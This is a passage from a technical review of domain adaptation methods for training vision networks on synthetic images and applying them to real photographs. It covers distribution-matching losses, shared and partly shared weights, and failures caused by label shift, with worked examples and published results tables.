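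Pairing every source image with every labelled target image produces many training pairs from few target labels. Motiian and colleagues used 2,000 images from MNIST as the source and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, as the target. One labelled target image for each of the ten digits gave 20,000 pairs, 2,000 of them with matching digits. Accuracy on USPS rose from 65.4% without adaptation to 85.0% with one labelled image per digit and 92.4% with five, and hardly changed with more. ADDA, the adversarial method with separate encoders, reached 89.4% using only unlabelled target images. From USPS to MNIST, five labels per digit gave 88.8%, slightly less than ADDA's 90.1%.

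On the Office photographs, with 31 classes and three labelled target images for each, average accuracy over the six transfers rose from 68.2% to 85.8%. Some of that gain comes from having target labels, which the baseline lacked. Motiian and colleagues also compared their loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the same few labels, and theirs did better on the digits. The gain on Office was much smaller, from 62.3% to 67.8%, when only 15 of the 31 classes had labelled target images. All these experiments moved between collections of photographs or scanned digits, so they are evidence about domain gaps in general, not about rendered images.

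Later systems often replace individual pairs with prototypes, which are the average feature vectors of each class. *rareboost3d* (2025) applies this to point clouds from laser scanners on cars. It stores one set of prototypes for real scans and another for synthetic scans, and trains each point's features to be similar to its own class's prototypes in both sets and dissimilar to the others. Fan and colleagues use class prototypes for game images and street photographs. Their photographs have no labels, so they use the network's own filtered predictions instead, and a wrong prediction can pull a region's features towards the wrong class.

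### Matching whole distributions

Without any labels, one can still compare the two collections of features. The most common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel $k(u,v)$, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. A usual choice is $k(u,v) = \exp(-\|u-v\|^2/\sigma)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. For $n$ synthetic features $s_i$ and $n'$ real features $r_j$,

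$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(s_i,s_{i'}) \;-\; \frac{2}{n n'}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,r_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n'^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(r_j,r_{j'}) .$$

This is the sum of the average similarities within each collection, minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose each image has a single feature, the two synthetic images have the values 0 and 1, the two photographs have 2 and 3, and $\sigma$ is 1. The average similarity is 0.68 within each collection and 0.10 between them, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.68 − 0.20, or about 1.17 when the terms are not rounded first. If the photographs also had the values 0 and 1, MMD² would be zero.

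The width $\sigma$ matters because the kernel is almost flat at distances much larger than $\sigma$. If the two collections were 10 units apart in this example, every cross term would be around $e^{-100}$ and the gradient would vanish, much as it does when a domain classifier is nearly always right. Summing kernels with different widths reduces this risk.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances, which record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, the loss is

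$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\| C_S - C_T \|_F^2 ,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one squares all the entries of the difference and adds them up. Take two features that each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5 on synthetic images and −0.5 on photographs. The matrices differ by 1 in two of their four entries, so the loss is 2/16 = 0.125. The formula ignores averages entirely: adding 5 to every feature of every photograph leaves it unchanged. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), which presents CORAL, also concedes that matching covariances may miss more complicated structure.

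Sun and Saenko tested the loss on Office with unlabelled target images. It raised average accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 72.1%, and a method that used MMD with several kernels reached 71.3%. When they trained the network without the loss, the CORAL distance between the domains grew to at least 100 times that of the aligned network. Ordinary training on the source can therefore increase the distance between the domains, even when it starts from ImageNet weights.

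Matching whole collections can also swap classes, as ADDA can. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) raises a related complaint about MMD in robot training, that it can overlook fine-grained correspondences. Its remedy is optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to assign simulated examples to real ones:

$$\min_{\Pi}\; \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\big( d_Z(z_i, z_j) + d_A(a_i, a_j) \big).$$

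Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the share of simulated example $i$ assigned to real example $j$, $d_Z$ is the distance between their features, and $d_A$ is the distance between the robot's actions in the two. A simulated picture of a gripper closing tends to be paired with a real picture of a gripper closing, and training then reduces the distance between their features. Comparing actions can give poor matches because simulated and real controllers differ, so the method can compare the robot's readings of its own position instead.

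*Bridging the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues, 2026) compares the distribution losses with adversarial training and with no alignment. The task was to classify large molecules in three-dimensional electron-microscope images of frozen cells. The training data were 750 simulated volumes and only three or five labelled real ones per class, with the real volumes taken from two datasets, Noble and Qiang. The table gives accuracy on real test volumes, averaged over ten runs.

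| Training | Noble, 3 per class | Noble, 5 per class | Qiang, 3 per class | Qiang, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 55.8 | 62.0 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
| Synthetic and real, no alignment | 62.3 | 62.1 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| With adversarial loss | 51.5 | 66.9 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| With MMD | 58.8 | 62.4 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
| With CORAL | 61.5 | 65.1 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Full system | 62.4 | 67.5 | 54.8 | 59.2 |

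MMD and CORAL each beat plain mixing in two of the four columns, and adversarial training did so in one. The full system, which also learns to alter the simulated volumes before they enter the network, came first in all four columns, but beat plain mixing by only 0.1 points in the first. Results varied by 3 to 15 points between runs, so most of these differences are weak evidence. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' own results, plain mixing beat real data alone by more than 10 points on Qiang, although they describe it as harmful there.

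Part of the explanation may be that training on a mix of synthetic and real data already aligns their features. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found that simulated and real features can move closer together without any alignment loss, depending on the proportions of the mixture. In nearly all its settings, closer features went with higher success rates for the robots, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

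MMD can also measure how close a synthetic dataset is to real images, without aligning any features. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) computed it on DINOv2 features and found that datasets closer to the real images generally improved a classifier more. Images made by altering real photographs were closer than those from generators trained to imitate the whole collection.

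### Shared and partly shared weights

When the two networks share all their weights, the same filters must turn a clean rendering and a noisy photograph into the same features. Suppose the photographs are exactly half as bright as the renderings. The first-layer filters then respond half as strongly to the photographs, and the later layers must compensate. A separate first layer for photographs, with every filter weight doubled, would remove the difference.

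Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua (2016), in *Beyond Sharing Weights for Deep Domain Adaptation*, therefore gave each domain its own stream. Some layers share their weights, and the rest have separate but linked weights. If $\theta^s_j$ and $\theta^t_j$ are the weights of layer $j$ in the source and target streams, the penalty for that layer is

$$r_j = \exp\!\big( \| a_j \theta^s_j + b_j - \theta^t_j \|^2 \big) - 1 ,$$

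where training also learns the two numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$. The penalty is zero whenever the target weights are a scaled and shifted copy of the source weights, so the doubling in the example costs nothing ($a_j = 2$, $b_j = 0$). Larger departures quickly become expensive. The full loss adds the label losses of both streams and an MMD term on the final features.

The main test was detecting small drones in photographs. The data included 200 real images of drones, 32,800 synthetic ones and 190,000 real image patches without a drone. The comparison method was Deep Domain Confusion, from 2014, which uses fully shared weights and an MMD loss. The score is average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

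| Training | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.314 |
| Real only | 0.575 |
| Synthetic and real, no alignment | 0.569 |
| Shared weights with MMD (Deep Domain Confusion) | 0.664 |
| Two streams, linked weights, no MMD | 0.673 |
| Two streams, MMD, weights not linked | 0.711 |
| Two streams, linked weights and MMD | 0.732 |

With 200 real drone images, the full method did slightly better than an ordinary network trained on 2,500. It also did better than the shared-weight method, though by a smaller margin, at locating eyes, noses and mouths in photographs of faces. After training on synthetic faces and 100 real ones, it located 62.8% of the points correctly, compared with 60.3% for the shared-weight method.

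To decide which layers to separate, Rozantsev and colleagues trained a network for every combination and picked the one with the lowest MMD between the two streams' outputs. On the drones, this picked the second-best combination, which scored 0.732 on the test images, compared with 0.757 for the best. The lowest MMD came from separating early layers for the drones and late layers for Office. Rozantsev and colleagues reason that synthetic and real drones differ mainly in low-level appearance, while the Office collections also differ in more complex ways.

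Motiian and colleagues found the opposite. With four labelled target images per digit, their accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.6% when they stopped sharing weights. They expected this, since a separate target stream can easily overfit to so few images. The two findings are compatible, because Rozantsev and colleagues also lost accuracy when they removed the link between the weights, and they too blamed overfitting. A 2017 follow-up, *Residual Parameter Transfer for Deep Domain Adaptation*, uses small auxiliary networks to compute the target stream's weights from the source stream's.

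### Domain Separation Networks

Partly shared weights give each domain its own way of reaching common features. Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, instead gave each domain a place to put what is not common. A shared encoder $E_c$ processes both kinds of image. Each domain also has a private encoder $E_p$, whose features are meant to hold things like the background or the sensor's noise. The classifier uses only the shared features. A decoder $D$ receives the sum of the shared and private features and has to rebuild the image from it. The total loss is

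$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{recon}} + \beta L_{\text{difference}} + \gamma L_{\text{similarity}} .$$

The task loss is cross-entropy on the labelled synthetic images. The reconstruction loss compares each image with the decoder's copy. If every pixel of the copy is off by the same amount, the loss is zero, so the network is trained to reproduce shapes rather than overall brightness. Without the reconstruction loss, the private encoders could produce useless outputs.

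The difference loss pushes shared and private features apart. Let each row of $H_c$ hold the shared features of one image, and each row of $H_p$ its private features. Then

$$L_{\text{difference}} = \| H_c^{s\top} H_p^s \|_F^2 + \| H_c^{t\top} H_p^t \|_F^2 ,$$

where $s$ and $t$ stand for source and target. Every entry of these matrices multiplies one shared feature by one private feature and adds up the products over the batch. The loss is zero when no shared feature goes along with any private one in this linear sense, although a more complicated dependence can survive. Finally, the similarity loss brings the shared features of the two domains together, either by MMD or with a domain classifier and gradient reversal.

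The experiments include the synthetic house numbers and traffic signs on which Ganin and colleagues tested adversarial training. A third task used LINEMOD, a set of photographs of small objects in clutter. The network learned from renderings of 11 objects on a black background, and had to name the object and estimate its rotation. The last column gives the average error in the rotation angle, so lower is better.

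| Method | House numbers | Traffic signs | Objects | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 86.7 | 85.1 | 47.3 | 89.2° |
| CORAL on fixed features | 85.2 | 86.9 | – | – |
| MMD | 88.0 | 91.1 | 72.4 | 70.6° |
| Adversarial (DANN) | 90.3 | 92.9 | 99.9 | 56.6° |
| Domain separation with MMD | 88.5 | 92.6 | 99.7 | 66.5° |
| Domain separation with adversarial loss | 91.2 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 53.3° |
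| Trained on labelled photographs | 92.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 6.5° |

Adversarial training beat MMD on every task. The private encoders improved on plain adversarial training by 0.9 points on house numbers and 0.2 on signs, a small gain for two extra encoders and a decoder. Combined with MMD, they added 0.5 points on house numbers, 1.5 on signs and 27 on the objects. When Bousmalis and colleagues removed the difference loss from their best model, accuracy fell below that of plain adversarial training, to 89.2% on house numbers and 91.9% on signs, so the extra parts are only useful if something forces the two kinds of feature apart.

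The object task shows that aligning features is much easier for recognising an object than for estimating its angle. Every good method recognised nearly all the objects, but the best angle error was eight times that of a network trained on labelled photographs.

Bousmalis and colleagues chose the settings of all methods using a small set of labelled target images, 1,000 for house numbers. They had tried the reverse validation that Ganin and colleagues recommend, but it did not always agree with accuracy on the test images. An engineer with no target labels should expect somewhat lower scores than these.

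### Rendering a partner for every photograph

Pose estimation allows a more direct way to make matched pairs. Given a 3D model of an object and its pose in a photograph, a program can render the object in the same pose. Rad, Oberweger and Lepetit (2017), in *Feature Mapping for Learning Fast and Accurate 3D Pose Inference*, drew the rendered object over the photograph, so both images in a pair had the same background.

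Their system has three parts. A feature extractor $f$ handles both kinds of image, and a predictor $h$ turns features into a pose. Between them sits a small mapping network $g$, which only the features of real images pass through. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{\text{synthetic}} \| h(f(x_s)) - y_s \|^2 + \beta \sum_{\text{real}} \| h(g(f(x_r))) - y_r \|^2 + \gamma \sum_{\text{pairs}} \| g(f(x_r)) - f(x_s) \|^2 ,$$

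with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, where $y$ is the correct pose. The last term moves the features of each photograph onto those of its rendered partner. The direction is deliberate. The program can render as many images as one likes (Rad and colleagues used 5 million), so the pose predictor learns mostly from synthetic features. The scarce photographs only have to teach the correction $g$.

The LINEMOD experiments had about 180 real training images per object. Training on synthetic images alone scored 12%, the share of test photographs in which the predicted pose put the object close enough to its true position in the picture.

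| Method | Correct poses |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 85.9 |
| Shared weights with MMD (Deep Domain Confusion) | 88.0 |
| Two streams, Rozantsev and colleagues | 90.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 90.8 |
| Feature mapping, Rad and colleagues | 93.4 |

Adding synthetic images to the baseline's training set did not raise its score, so the gain comes from the mapping rather than from the extra data. With the mapping, Rad and colleagues needed about half as many real images to reach the same accuracy. ADDA did worse than the other methods in these tests. They suggest that its features, designed for classification, may not retain enough information about the pose.

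The gain was larger for locating 14 hand joints in depth maps, which record distances instead of colours. The real maps contained heavy sensor noise that the synthetic ones lacked. The average error was 21.1 mm after training on synthetic maps alone and 7.4 mm with the mapping, compared with 12.3 mm for the best earlier method.

The mapping reduced the average difference between the mapped and synthetic feature values in a pair only from 1.60 to 1.30. In the pairs that Rad and colleagues inspected, it had mostly removed the few very large differences and left the small ones unchanged. A domain classifier might well still distinguish the mapped features from the synthetic ones, but the pose predictor no longer received the extreme values that had disrupted its predictions.

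To reach this accuracy, Rad and colleagues needed a 3D model of every object and its exact pose in every real training image, whereas the domain classifier in adversarial training needs only unlabelled photographs. A 3D model of a toy or a hand is easy to obtain, but rendering an exact match for a street photograph would require models of every building, car and pedestrian in it.

### Pairs made by generative models

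A generative model can supply the missing partner. Akada, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Domain Invariant Features for Depth Estimation*, trained one network to make renderings look like photographs and another to do the reverse, so that every image got a partner in the other style. They then trained the part of a depth-estimating network that produces the depth map, called the decoder, to give both partners the same features at every pixel. Their loss is the negative cosine similarity,

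$$-\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is −1 when the feature vectors $a$ and $b$ point the same way. It uses no different-class pairs to keep features apart. To prevent a collapse to a single point, they borrowed a device from earlier work: each step treats one partner's features as a constant and changes the network only through the other's.

They trained on Virtual KITTI with its depth labels and on unlabelled KITTI photographs, and compared the result with the method they had built on, retrained with the same settings. One standard error measure fell by 14.7%, but the typical error fell only from 5.70 to 5.50 metres. Networks trained on real depth measurements have typical errors below 3 metres.

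*Temporal Diffusion Bridge Model for Vessel Extraction Using Physics-informed Synthetic Data* (2026) presents a system for finding blood vessels in X-rays of the heart that trains on pairs of synthetic images. A simulator makes each pair by drawing different vessels over the same background. The loss pulls together the features at places where either image has a vessel, and pushes them away from the features at places that have none. This makes the features insensitive to the particular vessel drawn, but not to whether the image is synthetic, because the pairs contain no real images. The paper reports a remaining gap on some clinical cases and adds a separate loss on real recordings.

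The most closely matched pairs of real and synthetic images come from regenerating a photograph. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise in many small steps. DDIM inversion runs these steps backwards from a photograph, partway towards pure noise, and the model then removes the noise again to produce a copy. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) did this with two versions of Stable Diffusion. When the inversion stopped early, the copy was nearly identical to the photograph. Inverting further left stronger traces of the generator but changed the content little. *SFLD* (2025) made pairs this way and by training a generator from scratch to reproduce a single photograph.

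Both papers use the pairs to study or test detectors of generated images, which is the opposite of hiding an image's origin. The DRCT training method, which *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) describes as contrastive training on reconstruction pairs, also uses such pairs for detection. But the same pairs fit the matched-pair loss at the start of this section, which would train the network to give a photograph and its regenerated copy the same features. That would need no labels, 3D models or domain classifier.

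It could only reduce the appearance gap, though, because the copy takes its content from the photograph. In tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the generators' autoencoders accounted for only about 3 of the 27 or more points lost with generated images. If regeneration leaves similar traces, a network that ignored them perfectly would recover only a small part of that loss.

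## When features that hide an image's origin make the classifier worse

Adversarial training and most alignment losses reward features that have the same overall distribution on synthetic images and photographs. This can make a network worse at its task, sometimes worse than a network with no adaptation at all. The simplest case is when some classes are more common in one set than the other.

### Different proportions of the classes

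Suppose half the synthetic images show cars and half show buses, while 90% of the photographs show cars. Suppose also that alignment has succeeded completely, so that the features of both sets have exactly the same distribution. The classifier works only on these features, so it answers "car" equally often on both sets. Call that share $q$. The error on synthetic images is then at least $|q-0.5|$, and the error on photographs at least $|0.9-q|$. For every value of $q$,

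$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |q-0.5| + |0.9-q| \;\ge\; 0.4 .$$

A classifier that is perfect on the synthetic images has $q = 0.5$ and gets at least 40% of the photographs wrong. Researchers call a difference in class proportions between the two sets of images label shift. It is likely with synthetic data because a program can render as many buses as cars, while streets rarely contain equal numbers.

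In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) proved this limit and tested it on artificial points. Their source had two equally common classes and their target had a 10/90 split, so perfect alignment allowed at most 60% accuracy on the target. Domain-adversarial training reached 59.1%, while a network without adaptation reached 89.4%. When the target classes were equally common, adversarial training exceeded 99%. The same reversal occurred with handwritten digits, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5% when the target contained all ten digits, but lowered it from 74.3% to 50.0% when the target contained only the digits 0 to 4.

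Alignment is never perfect in practice, and the remaining differences between the two sets' features loosen the limit. If the best possible domain classifier has error rate $e$ on an equal mix of both sets, the shares of "car" answers in the two sets can differ by up to $1-2e$, and the minimum sum of the two errors drops from 0.4 to $0.4-(1-2e)$. At $e = 0.45$ the errors still add up to at least 0.3. At $e = 0.3$ the minimum is zero, so the limit no longer rules out a classifier that is right on both sets.

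The best-known result of this kind comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 .$$

Here $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the class proportions in the two domains, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the feature distributions. The inequality holds whenever the class proportions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. For 50/50 against 90/10 the label distance is 0.38, so perfectly aligned features give a lower limit of about 0.07, much weaker than 0.4. It still leads to the same conclusion, that better alignment eventually forces more errors when the class proportions differ. The limit also applies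 when the two domains have separate encoders, as in ADDA. Zhao and colleagues proved the inequality for two classes, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any number of classes.

### Perfect alignment with opposite labels

Hiding an image's origin can make the classifier worse even when both domains have the same class proportions. Zhao and colleagues show this with an example on a line. The source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. The target points lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is right on every point in both domains.

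A feature extractor that adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the source points with label 1 are now those above 1/2, and the target points with label 1 are those below it. Any answer a classifier gives at a position is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its source and target errors always add up to 1. A classifier with no error on the source is therefore wrong on every target point. The joint error of the best classifier, the third term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, has risen from 0 to 1.

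A different feature extractor would have aligned the classes correctly. Replacing each target point $x$ by $2-x$ also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, but puts label 1 above 1/2 in both domains. The two feature extractors have the same source error and both align the domains perfectly, so minimizing the training objective does not favor the correct one. *DIRL* (2020), on transferring robots from simulation to reality, calls this failure cross-label matching. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues does not reveal it, because the bound is zero when both domains have the same class proportions.

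### Discarding what the classifier needs

A feature extractor usually hides an image's origin by discarding information, some of which may matter for the task. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with two measurements per image, which we can think of as the brightness of the background and the thickness of the animal's muzzle. A thick muzzle always means a bear and a thin one a cat. In the synthetic images, bears have dark backgrounds and cats have light ones, while in the photographs the reverse is true.

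Suppose the feature extractor can keep only one measurement, either the muzzle or the brightness. Either choice aligns the two domains perfectly and lets a classifier label every synthetic image correctly. A classifier that uses the muzzle is also right on every photograph, but one that uses the brightness learns that dark means bear and is wrong on every photograph.

Generated images may create similar pressure in practice. The airliners in the study by Geng and colleagues often had the wrong number of engines, which a domain classifier could use as evidence that an image is synthetic. Training a feature extractor to hide the origin could then push it to drop the engine count, which helps identify the aircraft type.

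Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) state the trade-off in general form in *Robust Domain Adaptation*. If one feature extractor allows every classifier that another allows, and more, its divergence is at least as large and its best joint error is at least as small. Discarding information to make features more invariant therefore helps only if the divergence falls by more than the joint error rises, and nobody can check that without labelled photographs.

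Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the features nearly invertible, so that one could almost rebuild the image from them. This would justify the reconstruction loss in Domain Separation Networks, but they offer it only as a conjecture. A fully invertible feature extractor, however, would leave the two domains as separate as they were in the images.

Their own experiment suggests that lost information is not always to blame. They trained a domain-adversarial network on all MNIST digits, and its accuracy on the target fell steadily as they removed more and more digits from the unlabelled target set. They then froze the features and used target labels to train a new classifier on them. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features still contained enough information to recognise the digits, but the original classifier, which had learned from the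 source, separated the digits wrongly.

Zhao and colleagues tracked accuracy during training in four transfers between digit datasets. Accuracy on the target rose quickly and then declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. They attribute the decline to over-training the alignment, but overfitting to the source could also explain it, since Ganin and colleagues saw a larger decline without the domain classifier than with it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give clearer evidence that alignment can do harm. On digits with unequal class proportions, plain adversarial training got worse after a few epochs, while the same method with a correction for the proportions kept improving.

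### Correcting the class proportions

The correction by Tachet des Combes and colleagues weights each synthetic image in the domain loss by its class's share of the photographs divided by that class's share of the synthetic images. In the car and bus example, each synthetic car counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each synthetic bus 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The domain classifier then compares the photographs with a weighted synthetic set that is also 90% cars.

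If the real proportions are known, one could simply render the classes in those proportions. Usually they have to be estimated from unlabelled photographs. Let $C$ be a table whose entry $C_{y,y'}$ is the share of synthetic images that belong to class $y'$ and that the network assigns to class $y$. Let $\mu_y$ be the share of photographs it assigns to $y$. If the network makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains, the weights $w$ satisfy

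$$\mu = C\,w .$$

Suppose the network is right on 80% of each class. It then answers "car" on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the photographs. The two equations become $0.4w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 0.74$ and $0.1w_1 + 0.4w_2 = 0.26$, and solving them gives the correct weights, $w_1 = 1.8$ and $w_2 = 0.2$.

The method assumes that the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalized label shift. Under this assumption, they prove that the errors on the two domains add up to at most twice the error on the source class with the highest error. But alignment is supposed to produce this condition, so it does not hold at the start. Suppose the network recognises only 60% of the real cars but still 80% of the real buses. It then answers "car" on 56% of the photographs, and the equations give weights of 1.2 and 0.8, as if only 60% of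 the photographs showed cars. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights after each epoch, hoping that the weights and features improve together. They do not prove that the weights reach their true values, and in one experiment the weights came close but did not reach them.

They tested the method on VisDA, adapting from renderings to photographs. They also tested it on a version that kept only 30% of the synthetic images in half of the classes.

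| Method | VisDA as published | VisDA with unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Adversarial (DANN) | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| Adversarial, estimated weights | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| Adversarial, true weights | 64.2 | 62.1 |

Unequal classes reduced the benefit of adversarial training from 13.5 points to 3.8, and the estimated weights restored most of the lost benefit. Each score is the best test accuracy at any epoch, averaged over five runs. Picking that epoch requires labelled photographs, so an engineer without them should expect lower accuracy. The harm to plain adversarial training is probably greater than the table shows, because its accuracy tends to fall as training continues.

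### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues loosen the alignment instead of correcting the proportions. Ordinary alignment requires every region of the feature space to contain equal shares of the photographs and the synthetic images. Their version only requires each region's share of the photographs to be at most $1+\beta$ times its share of the synthetic images, so synthetic images may occupy regions with few photographs or none. In the car and bus example, the car region holds 90% of the photographs and 50% of the synthetic images, so $\beta$ has to be at least 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8.

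One way to implement this is to sort the synthetic images in each batch by how strongly the domain classifier scores them as photographs, and count only the top $1/(1+\beta)$ in the domain loss. With $\beta = 0.8$ that is 56% of the synthetic images, enough to include all the cars and a few buses, in a ratio of 90 to 10. The method needs no estimate of the class proportions, but it requires choosing $\beta$. Too small a value rules out a good classifier, and a larger one weakens the guarantee, in which the source error is multiplied by $1+\beta$.

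On the artificial points where plain adversarial training scored 59.1%, all five relaxed versions reached at least 99.5% with $\beta = 4$. But when the USPS target contained only the digits 0 to 4, the relaxed versions scored between 71.6% and 81.0%, against 74.3% without adaptation. Relaxing the alignment thus removed most of the damage, but did not always beat training without adaptation.

Relaxed alignment can still match the wrong classes. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target images form connected groups with one label each, and that each group overlaps with source images of the same label. For example, if the source has small and medium cats and dogs and the target has medium and large ones, the medium animals provide the overlap. It is doubtful that synthetic images meet this condition, since Odunlami and colleagues could separate current generators' images from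 photographs almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover domains with no overlap.

### Aligning class by class

Another response is to match synthetic buses with real buses and synthetic trains with real trains. When the real photographs are unlabelled, the network's own predictions usually serve as their class labels.

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used version called CDAN. Its domain classifier receives every product of a feature and a class probability. If an image has the features (3, 1), and the network gives it 90% for bus and 10% for train, the domain classifier receives (2.7, 0.9) for bus and (0.3, 0.1) for train. Differences between real and synthetic buses then appear mainly in the numbers for buses. With 2,048 features and 12 classes, there would be 24,576 products. When there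 are more than 4,096, CDAN replaces them with a shorter random combination. Long and colleagues warn that relying on uncertain predictions is risky, and one variant gives confident predictions more weight.

CDAN cannot detect swapped classes. If the features of bus photographs lie among those of synthetic trains, the network labels the photographs "train", and the products look like those of ordinary trains. The class probabilities are computed from the features, so the products contain no additional information. Bouvier and colleagues prove that with an unlimited domain classifier CDAN is equivalent to plain adversarial training, and the limit from unequal class proportions applies to it as well. However, CDAN makes it easier for a domain classifier of limited size to find differences within classes, which can help considerably. On the unequal version of VisDA, CDAN scored 60.2%, compared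 with 52.9% for plain adversarial training. Estimated weights raised CDAN's score to 65.8%.

Other methods use predictions more directly, as pseudo-labels that decide which class a photograph is aligned with. On VisDA, these labels are often wrong at first. According to *Energy-Based Pseudo-Label Refining for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025), a network trained only on the renderings averages 48.0% accuracy per class on the photographs, and does extremely poorly on knives and trucks. If it labels a truck "bus", class-wise alignment moves the truck's features towards those of the synthetic buses, which makes the mistake harder to undo.

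*TCSA-UDA* (2025), a method for medical images, starts class-wise alignment only after a warm-up period. It aligns the average features of each class, so a few mislabelled pixels have little effect. It also updates those averages slowly and gives the alignment loss little weight compared with the other losses. These precautions protect against scattered labelling errors, but if the network labels most trucks as buses, the average for buses will be wrong.

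Two studies from 2025 tried class-wise alignment to adapt networks from synthetic to real images. *Bridging Synthetic and Real-World Domains* started from 5,000 labelled images of smoke, 4,000 of them synthetic, and tested on images from cameras near Dutch factories. It used one domain classifier for smoke and one for background, so that aligning clouds and steam would not distort the features of smoke. A network trained on the source images produced the pseudo-labels for the target images. In some runs, volunteers or experts checked these labels by marking one-second video clips as showing smoke or not. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of smoke pixels that the network finds with the share of pixels it labels as smoke that are correct.

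| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Labelled source images only | 0.079 |
| Earlier method without domain classifiers, labels checked by volunteers | 0.083 |
| Two domain classifiers, unchecked labels | 0.387 |
| Two domain classifiers, labels checked by volunteers | 0.414 |
| Two domain classifiers, labels checked by experts | 0.448 |

Better pseudo-labels clearly helped, even though nobody marked where the smoke was in the images. The jump from 0.083 to 0.387 is weaker evidence for class-wise alignment, because *Bridging Synthetic and Real-World Domains* does not compare its two domain classifiers with a single one for all features. The gain may come from adversarial training in general or from other parts of the system.

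The other study, *GTA-CRIME*, did not use pseudo-labels, because both the game videos and the real ones had true labels. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) staged shootings and stabbings in Grand Theft Auto V and recorded them from the position of surveillance cameras, to improve detectors of violence in real surveillance video. A small network learned to change the features of the game videos, separately for each class, until an adversary could not distinguish them from those of real videos. The real videos' features did not change, so alignment could not remove information from them. The score is the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a violent frame above an ordinary one.

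| Detector (type of features) | Real videos only | Plus game videos | Plus aligned game videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM (I3D) | 85.4 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| UR-DMU (I3D) | 86.0 | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| MGFN (I3D) | 82.6 | 79.4 | 83.6 |
| CLIP-TSA (CLIP) | 78.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| VadCLIP (CLIP) | 76.3 | 77.1 | 77.1 |

With features from I3D, a network for recognising actions in video, the raw game videos made the classifier worse, but with alignment they improved it slightly. With CLIP features, the raw videos already helped, and alignment added at most 0.3 points. The test set had only 56 videos, so differences of a point are weak evidence. Even with known labels, the classes did not match exactly. The real data had no separate class for stabbing, so Kim and colleagues aligned the staged stabbings with real fights.

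### Features that transfer and features that separate the classes

Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that good features must be both transferable, meaning they follow the same distribution in both domains, and discriminative, meaning they contain what is needed to tell the classes apart. They prove that alignment and low source error ensure both properties for the source images, but only transferability for the target images. The label loss separates synthetic buses from synthetic trains, but no comparable loss does this for the photographs.

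This explains why adversarial methods often improve when researchers add a loss on the target images, such as cross-entropy on pseudo-labels. Qiang and colleagues add a contrastive term intended to preserve fine differences among the target images. They also relax the alignment, for the same reason as Wu and colleagues, and report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

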